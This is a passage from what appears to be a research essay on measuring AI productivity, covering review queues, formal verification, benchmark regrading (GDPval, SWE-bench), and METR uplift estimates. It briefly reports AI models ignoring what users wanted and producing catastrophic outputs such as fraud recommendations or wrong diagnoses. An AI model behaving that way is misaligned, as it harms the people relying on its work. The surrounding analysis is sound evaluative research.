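Here λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, and *T* is the hours of attention each task needs. Because *T* is squared, a four-hour task adds 16 times as much to the numerator as a one-hour task, though it is only four times as much work.

Suppose every task takes exactly 60 minutes by hand. With AI, 90% of tasks need a 30-minute review, and the other 10% need the same review plus 210 minutes of repair. The average falls to 51 minutes, but the mean of *T*² rises from 1 to 1.825. The formula gives these results:

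| Tasks arriving per 10 hours | Wait by hand (minutes) | Wait with AI | Wait plus work by hand | Wait plus work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 63 | 57 |
| 5 | 30 | 48 | 90 | 99 |
| 7 | 70 | 95 | 130 | 146 |
| 9 | 270 | 210 | 330 | 261 |

When five tasks arrive every ten hours, AI saves nine minutes of work per task, but tasks finish nine minutes later on average than they would by hand. When only one arrives, tasks rarely queue and finish sooner with AI. They also finish sooner with AI when nine arrive, because a team working by hand is then so close to its limit that any reduction in work greatly shortens the queue. If eleven arrived, a team working by hand would have an ever-growing queue, and it would have to use AI for more than about 61% of tasks to keep up.

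In Bartolucci and Vivo's main numerical example, tasks also average 60 minutes by hand and 51 with AI, but the time per task with AI varies less than in the table above. AI lengthens the wait when fewer than about 7.6 tasks arrive every ten hours. Because it also saves nine minutes on the task itself, the average task finishes at most about one minute later than it would by hand. A large slowdown requires longer repairs, which are hard to measure because they are rare.

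The result also depends on work by hand taking a predictable amount of time. If that time varied as much, relative to its average, as the time for work with AI, the lower average time with AI would shorten the queue at every arrival rate. The time needed for programming tasks, for example, can vary a lot even without AI. The model treats the team as a single pool of attention, so it can't represent a company where AI relieves junior staff but overloads the senior staff who review their code.

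A long queue can also lead people to check less. Each minute of review delays all the waiting tasks, so it makes sense to skip drafts that look fairly safe. In another example from Bartolucci and Vivo, reviewers at first skip drafts with less than an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and reviewers start to skip drafts with less than a 33% chance. Because this is a rational response to the queue, telling reviewers to be more careful would not help unless they also had more time.

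### What computer-checked proofs can and cannot settle

Computers can check some kinds of work. A formal proof sets out a mathematical argument so precisely that a program called a proof checker can confirm every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is an ideal job for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, which takes computing time but doesn't require a person to find the mistake.

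Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Nobody needs to read all 13 million lines of that proof. A sceptical mathematician can check that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem and rely on the proof checker to verify the steps.

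Formal proofs about software used to take too much expert work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. The proofs amount to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is too much for anyone to check by reading.

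But a proof covers only what its specification describes. For example, Anthropic proved that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error. The proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of chip, with inputs up to a set size, and the library could still return a wrong answer without crashing. Similarly, proving that the invoice export from the first section never crashes would not reveal that it leaves out invoices from other time zones. To catch that bug, someone would first have to specify which date counts for a customer abroad, and a developer who thought of that question might well have avoided the bug anyway.

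Specifications can contain mistakes too. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the company's attempt to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The attempt uncovered a real bug and took one to two times as long as writing the paper about the system. But a mistake in the material accepted without proof made one theorem weaker than the company intended. A proof checker can't detect this, because a weaker theorem can still have a valid proof. Claude happened to prove the stronger version as well. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the material easier for people to review.

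### When the checker is wrong

Sometimes a person rejects an AI's answer and the AI turns out to be right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the correct final answer to 49 of them. Several correct answers were first counted as wrong because the experts' solutions contained errors, which the AI had found. Two questions also didn't specify which conventions to use, so Chandra and colleagues had to accept more than one answer.

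A physicist who gives an AI agent a new problem has no known answer to compare its result with, and repeating the calculation by hand could take a day. So even an agent that is right 98% of the time may save little work if the physicist insists on an independent check.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports many more faulty rejections on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts. An audit of 98 physics questions that an AI had apparently failed attributed 86 of the failures to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the AI.

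As models improve, the checker's mistakes cause a larger share of the disagreements between the two. If an AI is wrong on 2% of questions and the answer key on 4%, errors in the key cause about two thirds of the disagreements. A reviewer who always trusted the key would reject more right answers than wrong ones. An expert has to work through each disagreement to settle it, which is expensive even when the AI is right.

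### Will better models be cheaper to check?

Better models should usually reduce the time spent checking the same work, because checking is less worthwhile when faults are rare. In the 120-minute task from the previous section, when one output in ten is faulty, reviewing every output saves time only if a missed fault wastes more than about 7 hours. When one in a hundred is faulty, a missed fault has to waste more than 54 hours. For much ordinary work, people could then stop reviewing every output.

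They would first need evidence that faults are that rare. If someone carefully checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are faulty. At 25 minutes per output, this takes 125 hours. That is practical for a company with thousands of similar tasks, but not for a person with 50. A new model or a different kind of task may require another test.

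The remaining faults may also be harder to notice. Suppose a better model reduces the share of faulty outputs from 10% to 1%, but reviewers miss half of the faults instead of a fifth. The number of faults that get through still falls from 2 per hundred outputs to 0.5. Even if reviewers missed every fault, only 1 per hundred would get through, so worse reviewing could not cancel out the model's improvement in this example. The total damage could still rise if the remaining faults were much more harmful.

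More reliable models need fewer checks, but the savings can disappear if people give them longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. By Liang's formula, a person who wants at least an 80% chance of success between checks has to check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a 1,000-step project. At 99.9% reliability, the interval grows to 223 steps, and the same project needs about 4 checks. But a 10,000-step project at 99.9% reliability needs about 45 checks, and each may involve reading ten times as much work as a check at 99%.

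Better models can also produce more work than people can check. In 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws, and the model reported an estimated 6,202 serious ones. By the time of an early progress update, people had assessed 1,752 of these, mostly at independent security firms, and 90.6% were real. Reviewers had to examine about 11 reports to find each false one, and more than 4,000 were still waiting to be checked.

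## From faster tasks to more valuable output

Suppose a company correctly counts the time spent checking, fixing and integrating AI's work, and finds that AI still saves its developers an hour on each three-hour feature. It still doesn't know how much more they will achieve in a year. They may build more features because each takes less time, but the extra ones may be worth less than those they would have built anyway. They also spend part of the week on meetings and planning, which take as long as before and limit what faster coding can add.

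### Three measures of the same working day

In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI lets people do the tasks that made up a typical day before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they don't use it for. Value uplift is how much AI changes the total value of what they produce, allowing for the change in which tasks they do.

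In METR's example, an engineer spends eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't make documents faster to write. The engineer still spends four hours a day on each kind of work.

| | Hours each, before AI | Number per day, before AI | Hours each, with AI | Number per day, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
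| Documents | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |

The old tasks took 8 hours and would take 6 with AI, so uplift on them is 8/6, or +33%. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, so uplift on them is 12/8, or +50%. Value uplift lies between these two figures, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If the day's value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or +41%.

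The three uplift figures differ more as the speedup grows. If an AI tool cuts an engineer's time on a pull request from five hours to one, that engineer's uplift is +67% on old tasks, +124% in value and +200% on new tasks.

Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. When beef becomes more expensive, people buy more chicken, so the measured rise in prices depends on whether statisticians price the old shopping basket (a Laspeyres index) or the new one (a Paasche index). A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that, under certain assumptions, the true change in the cost of living lies between the two. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) applies this result to time, treating the hours a task takes as its price.

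In the example, the engineer could use AI to finish the old tasks in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix, producing a third more of everything. The engineer chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much, so value uplift is at least 33%. Before AI, the engineer could have produced two thirds of the new mix in eight hours, but preferred four documents and four pull requests. These must be worth at least two thirds as much as the new mix, so value uplift is at most 50%.

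This argument assumes that doing a third more of every task produces a third more value. It also assumes that people choose their tasks to get the most value and that they know how much AI helps with each. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, Toby Ord criticised the assumptions about value. Cunningham and Whitfill conceded that they had simplified, but said their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

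The assumption about knowledge looks weaker. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People may also use AI on unsuitable work as practice for later, and there is no standard way to divide a job into tasks. METR acknowledges that such factors could reverse the order. Suppose the engineer's manager wrongly believes AI speeds up documents and asks for six, which leaves time for four pull requests. These tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 10 without it. Uplift on new tasks is then 25%, below the 33% on old tasks, and value rises by only 22% under the square-root rule.

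### Work that people do only because AI made it cheap

The gap between time saved and value gained can be very large for tasks that nobody would have done by hand. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. One of the two economists behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. The apps would once have taken months of effort. Earlier tools had already reduced that effort, and he still hadn't built them, so they can't have been worth very much to him.

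In an invented example, an app takes 100 hours to build by hand, 10 hours with an older AI tool and 1 hour with a new one, and a developer builds it only when the new tool arrives. If the developer spends seven hours on ordinary work and one on the app, the day's work would have taken 107 hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 107/8, or more than thirteenfold. But the developer chose not to build the app when it took 10 hours, so it is worth less than 10 hours of ordinary work. The whole day is therefore worth less than 17 ordinary hours, and value uplift is at most about 2.1x. If the app is worth only slightly more than the hour it took, there is almost no value uplift.

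Some work that people would otherwise have skipped is still valuable. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have done without it. In April 2026, for example, a set of more than 800 fixes made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Customers who no longer see those errors benefit, but Anthropic evidently hadn't thought the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time.

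Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks help explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. Limited use of AI is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity growth still appeared small. National statistics would look much the same whether few firms used AI or many used it for work of little value.

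### When the rest of the job sets the limit

In computing, Amdahl's law describes how the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole. A job is less rigid than a computer program, because people can often do more of one kind of work and less of another. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, uses a standard formula from economics that covers both cases. If AI makes people *g* times faster at tasks that used to take a share β of their time, output grows by the factor

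U = [(1 − β) + β × g^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work replaces another. When σ is 0, the two are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is very large, they are close substitutes, like butter and margarine. When σ is 1, people keep dividing their time as before, and the formula reduces to U = g^β.

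Cunningham calculates how much someone's output grows when tasks that take a tenth of their time become five times faster. The answer depends heavily on whether that tenth was measured before or after the person had AI.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain if the task took 10% of time before AI | Gain if it takes 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
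| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

With perfect complements, people spend less time on a task once it becomes faster, so a task that takes 10% of their time now must have taken about 36% before. With an elasticity of 2, they spend more time on it, so the same task must have taken only about 2% before. A study that records people's hours only after they start using AI therefore can't calculate the gain without assuming a value for σ. A study that records hours both before and after can estimate σ.

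Cunningham also imagines using ChatGPT for five minutes a day to do literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. If he already spent five minutes a day on such reviews before he had ChatGPT, and got less done, then σ is 1, β is about 1% and *g* is 96. His output has therefore grown by about 5%, even though he seems to do nearly 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. Cunningham suspects that language models mostly speed up tasks on which people would otherwise spend little time, such as fact-checking and making charts.

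Anthropic illustrates the opposite problem, in which other work limits the gain. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

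### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in the years before coding agents. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

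In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for a researcher's total output. His calculation is his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If code output grows by a factor *M* and σ is 1, then

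U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

AI would then be as useful as making each researcher 2.83 times faster at everything.

One might expect the answer to change a great deal if coding and other research work are complements or substitutes, but it hardly does.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
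| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The table holds total code output at eight times its old level. If the two kinds of work are complements, researchers move their time away from coding, so each remaining hour must produce far more code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel. Kwa rules out the lowest values of σ because he doubts that researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding. The two kinds of work can't be perfect complements, because code output could then at most double, however fast coding became.

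The uplift is this stable only because *M*, the growth in code output, happens to be eight, and the effects cancel most closely when *M* is near 7.4, the square of *e*. If code output had grown fortyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.6x with σ at 0.5 and 11x with σ at 2. Even with eightfold growth, the assumed share of time spent coding matters more than σ. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With a share of one third, uplift would be exactly 2x, and with 70% it would be 4.3x.

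The assumption that new code is worth as much as old code is also doubtful. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code. When Kwa allows for this, the estimate falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (plausible range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, which lowers the estimate to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

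Some of the code may be barely useful. People at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, or a complete second statistical analysis to check one result. Kwa argues that such code still has some value. If AI makes someone less than 25 times faster at producing it, and they choose to do that instead of coding by hand, then code that would have taken an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour of ordinary coding. But this reasoning fails if people write code for fun, which Kwa thinks is possible.

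Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, finds it plausible that a single researcher's output has doubled but thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. Rush estimates that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown by only about 2.5 times. Kwa's simple formula then gives 1.6x. On wordiness, Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. The later rise to eight times is therefore hard to attribute to wordier code unless the newer models are much wordier, and he has seen little sign of that.

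There are also reasons to expect a higher number. If AI made researchers 1.3 times faster at everything besides coding, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x. Since modest changes to his assumptions can move the result above or below 2x, the line count alone is weak evidence that researchers' output has doubled. Anthropic could narrow the range with internal records of how its researchers spend their time and how much of the new code they use.

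### A faster researcher and faster research

AI research also needs computing power, or compute, to train models and run experiments. If researchers work twice as fast with the same number of chips, they will have more ideas than they can test. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research equals researcher speed raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83x per researcher speeds up research by only 1.77x. To double the pace, researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as fast.

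This could explain why Anthropic's assessment sounded much lower. In April 2026 it put AI's effect on its overall progress "well short of" a sustained doubling, the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both can be true, because Kwa estimated a researcher's output and Anthropic estimated the pace of research.

The threshold counts only acceleration from AI, but progress also speeds up as companies buy more chips. According to Kwa, compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes research 1.6 times faster each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would be about five times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just reach the threshold.

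### From Claude conversations to the whole economy

Economists face the same problems on a much larger scale when they estimate what AI will do for a country. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, started from 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. For each one, Claude estimated how long the work would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI had cut the time by 80%.

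Claude's estimates are rough, but human estimates are not much better. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, developers' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the actual time, and Claude's had 0.44. A more serious problem is that Claude has no information about what happens after a conversation ends. Tamkin and McCrory say they couldn't account for time users later spent checking or refining the output, so the 80% is closer to a gross saving than a net one.

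Tamkin and McCrory used Hulten's theorem to estimate the effect of faster tasks on the whole economy. The theorem multiplies each task's share of the economy by the logarithm of its speedup and sums the results, which amounts to setting σ to 1. The shares came from wage statistics and O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation. As METR reconstructs the calculation, people regularly used Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of wages, so a fivefold speedup gives a gain of roughly 17% (0.11 × ln 5). That is 1.8% a year over the ten years Tamkin and McCrory allow for everyone to adopt AI. They present the figure as an exercise because it assumes that AI will not improve in that time.

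The shares describe work before AI. If people shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up, that alone would make the estimate too low, but METR thinks the estimate is probably too high overall. Each O*NET task is a group of smaller jobs, and people use Claude for the ones where it helps most, so a fivefold speedup on those is weak evidence about the rest. If the speedup applied to only half the work in each group, the gain would fall to about 9%, or 0.9% a year.

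Windfall Trust finds METR's examples unconvincing because chatbots can translate a text or write a memo from start to finish and because O*NET tasks are already narrow. That is a fair reply about translation, but O*NET has a single task for preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents", and a fivefold speedup on a letter is poor evidence of the speedup on a financial statement. METR's point about choice also applies to narrow tasks, since a translator can give Claude the easy paragraphs and keep the hard ones.

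In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in its *Economic Index*, a regular report on how people use Claude. Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory analysed a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from the API, through which companies build Claude into their own software. The data came from November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. This time Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, and the economists multiplied the time saved on each task by that task's success rate.

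| Added to annual US productivity growth, in percentage points | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Counting task success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Counting task success, with σ at 0.5 within each occupation | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Appel and colleagues included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the sample. They chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier study's estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year, so the match between the two results is not independent confirmation. Including much rarer tasks would have raised their estimate to about 5 percentage points a year.

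The *Economic Index* also corrects only mildly for failures, because it treats a failed task as saving no time, when it may waste some. Take a 90-minute task that needs 18 minutes with AI and succeeds two times out of three. The mild correction gives a speedup of 2.9x. If the user has to redo every failure by hand, the average time is 18 + 90/3 = 48 minutes, a speedup of 1.9x. Making the same adjustment for every task would cut the 1.8 percentage points to about 0.7 instead of 1.2. The milder correction makes more sense when a task has many parts and people use AI only for the parts it does well.

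Newer models and more experienced users should make failures rarer and the correction smaller. In the March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) cites a June Anthropic report in which 93% of Claude conversations produced useful outcomes. That number can't simply replace the success rates from January, because a conversation can be useful without completing the task.

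## Benchmarks regraded to include human costs

Anthropic's economy-wide estimates relied on Claude to guess how long tasks take and whether they succeeded. A more direct method is to collect tasks that experts have done by hand, have other experts judge a model's attempts, and time the judging. That gives most of the numbers needed to turn a benchmark score into an estimate of net uplift.

### GDPval: from 90 times as fast to 1.12 times

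Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *GDPval* (2025). They collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and the finished product the professional delivered, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

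For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled products by people and models. Each comparison took more than an hour. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from a model, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

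OpenAI then estimated how much time and money its own models would save, using four quantities:

- *H* is the time a professional needs for the task, 404 minutes on average.
- *M* is the time the model needs, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- *R* is the time an expert needs to review the result, 109 minutes on average.
- *w* is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's work. It was 39% for GPT-5.

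Dividing *H* by *M* makes GPT-5 look 90 times as fast as a professional. But suppose the professional reviews the model's work and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is then

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12x. The formula is a simple case of the one for net gain earlier, with no missed faults and no setup cost. If the professional instead lets the model try up to *n* times, and reviews each attempt, the expected time is

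T = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)^n]/w + (1 − w)^n × H

With unlimited attempts, this becomes (M + R)/w.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup, model's time only | Speedup with review and one attempt | Speedup with review and unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

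Counting review and rework reverses the order of the models. GPT-4o has the shortest working time of the four, but it is the only one that makes the professional slower. With unlimited attempts, it needs eight on average, and reviewing them takes more than 14 hours for a task that takes the professional less than seven. A model must win about 28% of the time to break even, and o4-mini's win rate is barely above that. Counting review also shrinks the savings in money. A professional costs 474 times as much as GPT-5 if only the computing bill counts, but 1.18 times as much if the model gets one attempt and the professional reviews it.

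### What the GDPval estimate leaves out

GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task by this calculation, so a modest amount of omitted work could cancel the gain. Some omissions instead make the calculation understate the gain.

| Cost | How the estimate treats it | Effect on the estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | Takes no time | Too high |
| Reviewing AI output | Takes as long as grading did | Unclear |
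| Repairing faulty output | The professional starts again from nothing | Too low |
| Missed errors | Never happen | Too high |
| Setup and integration | Cost nothing | Too high |
| Reviewing and correcting human work | Costs nothing | Too low |

Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models all the context they needed in the prompt. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. In an office, somebody has to write those detailed instructions. If that takes 44 minutes more than the professional would need to get started without AI, it cancels out the time saved.

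The review time was actually measured, which is rare, but the graders' job was slightly different from a user's. A user has no professional's finished product to compare with the model's, as the graders did, and is responsible for the result, so a real review might take longer. It could also be shorter, because the graders had to read at least two products and justify their choice. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the assumption that review always identifies the good outputs is generous.

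The win rate is a much stricter standard than most employers would use, because a product can lose to an experienced professional's work and still be good enough. Other experts re-examined the GPT-5 products that had lost. They called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they preferred the model's version. Most of the rest were "acceptable but subpar". This suggests that at most about 18% of GPT-5's products were unfit for use. If the professional redid only those, the speedup would be about 2.2x instead of 1.12x.

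About 3% of the losing products, or just under 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If reviewers missed a fifth of these, about one task in 270 would have a catastrophic result. The 44 minutes saved per task would then be lost if each such case took more than 200 hours to put right, which is easy to imagine for a wrong diagnosis, though it may be unlikely for a slide deck.

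The published speedups are calculated for the average task, but the models won more often on tasks of under two hours than on longer ones, so the work that has to be redone is longer than average. Suppose half of the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 wins 60% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 18%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the expected time with AI is now 424 minutes, a small loss instead of a gain. These two groups are invented, and a professional who noticed the pattern could do the long tasks without AI. The figures for unlimited attempts also assume, like cost-of-pass, that the attempts are independent.

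Newer models presumably win more often than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. But even if a model delivered instantly and always beat the professional, 109 minutes of review would limit the speedup to 3.7x. To go beyond that, people would have to review faster or leave some of the work unreviewed.

The model's own time and price now matter more too. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on an index of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task on GDPval, but the tasks differ, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. Adding a 45-minute wait to 109 minutes of review would lower the maximum speedup from 3.7x to 2.6x.

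### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Many coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an expert to grade solutions. They give an agent a real problem from an open-source project, then check its code with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. METR has twice compared such scores with what a reviewer would think of the code.

In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 57%. METR's staff then read one attempt for each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could merge without substantial extra work, even though four had passed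 the tests.

All four of those lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests didn't catch. Each of these problems is a small job to fix, but all 15 attempts had at least three of the five kinds METR looked for.

None of the agent's attempts was mergeable as submitted. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Writing the code by hand took 78 minutes, so a developer who repaired every attempt would still save time if specifying and reviewing each one took less than 36 minutes in total. METR warns that the repair times are very rough. Its staff didn't maintain the projects, and they could see the developers' finished solution, which someone working on a new problem could not.

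The tasks came from METR's first developer trial, in which AI slowed people down, and the study helps explain why. Both projects have unusually high standards, so a small company might have accepted some of the code. Commenters on *METR Research Update*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the sample was small and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted. They asked for the study to be repeated with a newer model.

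METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), dealt with several of these objections. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. Maintainers decide what a project accepts. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, then a standard benchmark for coding agents, and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

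The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, without knowing which changes those were. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ in taste, so even good code is not always accepted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test score, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

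The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes also failed to fix the problem properly. More of Claude Opus 4's failures concerned only code quality, such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Claude models. Style problems usually take less work to fix than code that doesn't function correctly, so the work needed to repair a rejected change may have fallen faster than the number of rejections.

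METR also sees weak evidence that benchmarks increasingly exaggerate progress. The test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than the acceptance rates, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review, so a change rejected in this study might still be merged in practice after revision. METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the problems. However, the maintainers had to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. Calculating a net gain would require the total time until a change is good enough to merge, which METR proposes measuring in a future study.

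The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026. Repeating the study with them would probably require different tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its problems or solutions may have been in models' training data.

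Tests can also be too strict. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, developers write tests to check one specific change, so a different but equally good solution may fail. This was uncommon in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at some failed attempts at 27 problems and found valid solutions to only one problem.

### The budget at which people overtake an agent

Both of METR's code studies stopped after one attempt, but a user can keep paying an agent to improve its work. In July 2026, METR published a way to compare what agents and people achieve with the same budget. It applies to problems where the score can keep improving, such as making a program run faster.

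Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and cheaply and then get stuck. People start more slowly but keep going. If *g*(*x*) is the improvement an agent has made after spending *x* dollars, and *c* is what it costs people to make a 1% improvement, then people with the same budget improve the program by *x*/*c* percent. The expenditure horizon, mentioned earlier, is the budget at which the two are equal:

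g(x) = x/c

If an agent's returns never fall below those of people, the curves don't cross and it has no expenditure horizon.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Some of their inventions, such as a training method called Muon, are now widely used, so the contest resembles real AI research on a very small scale.

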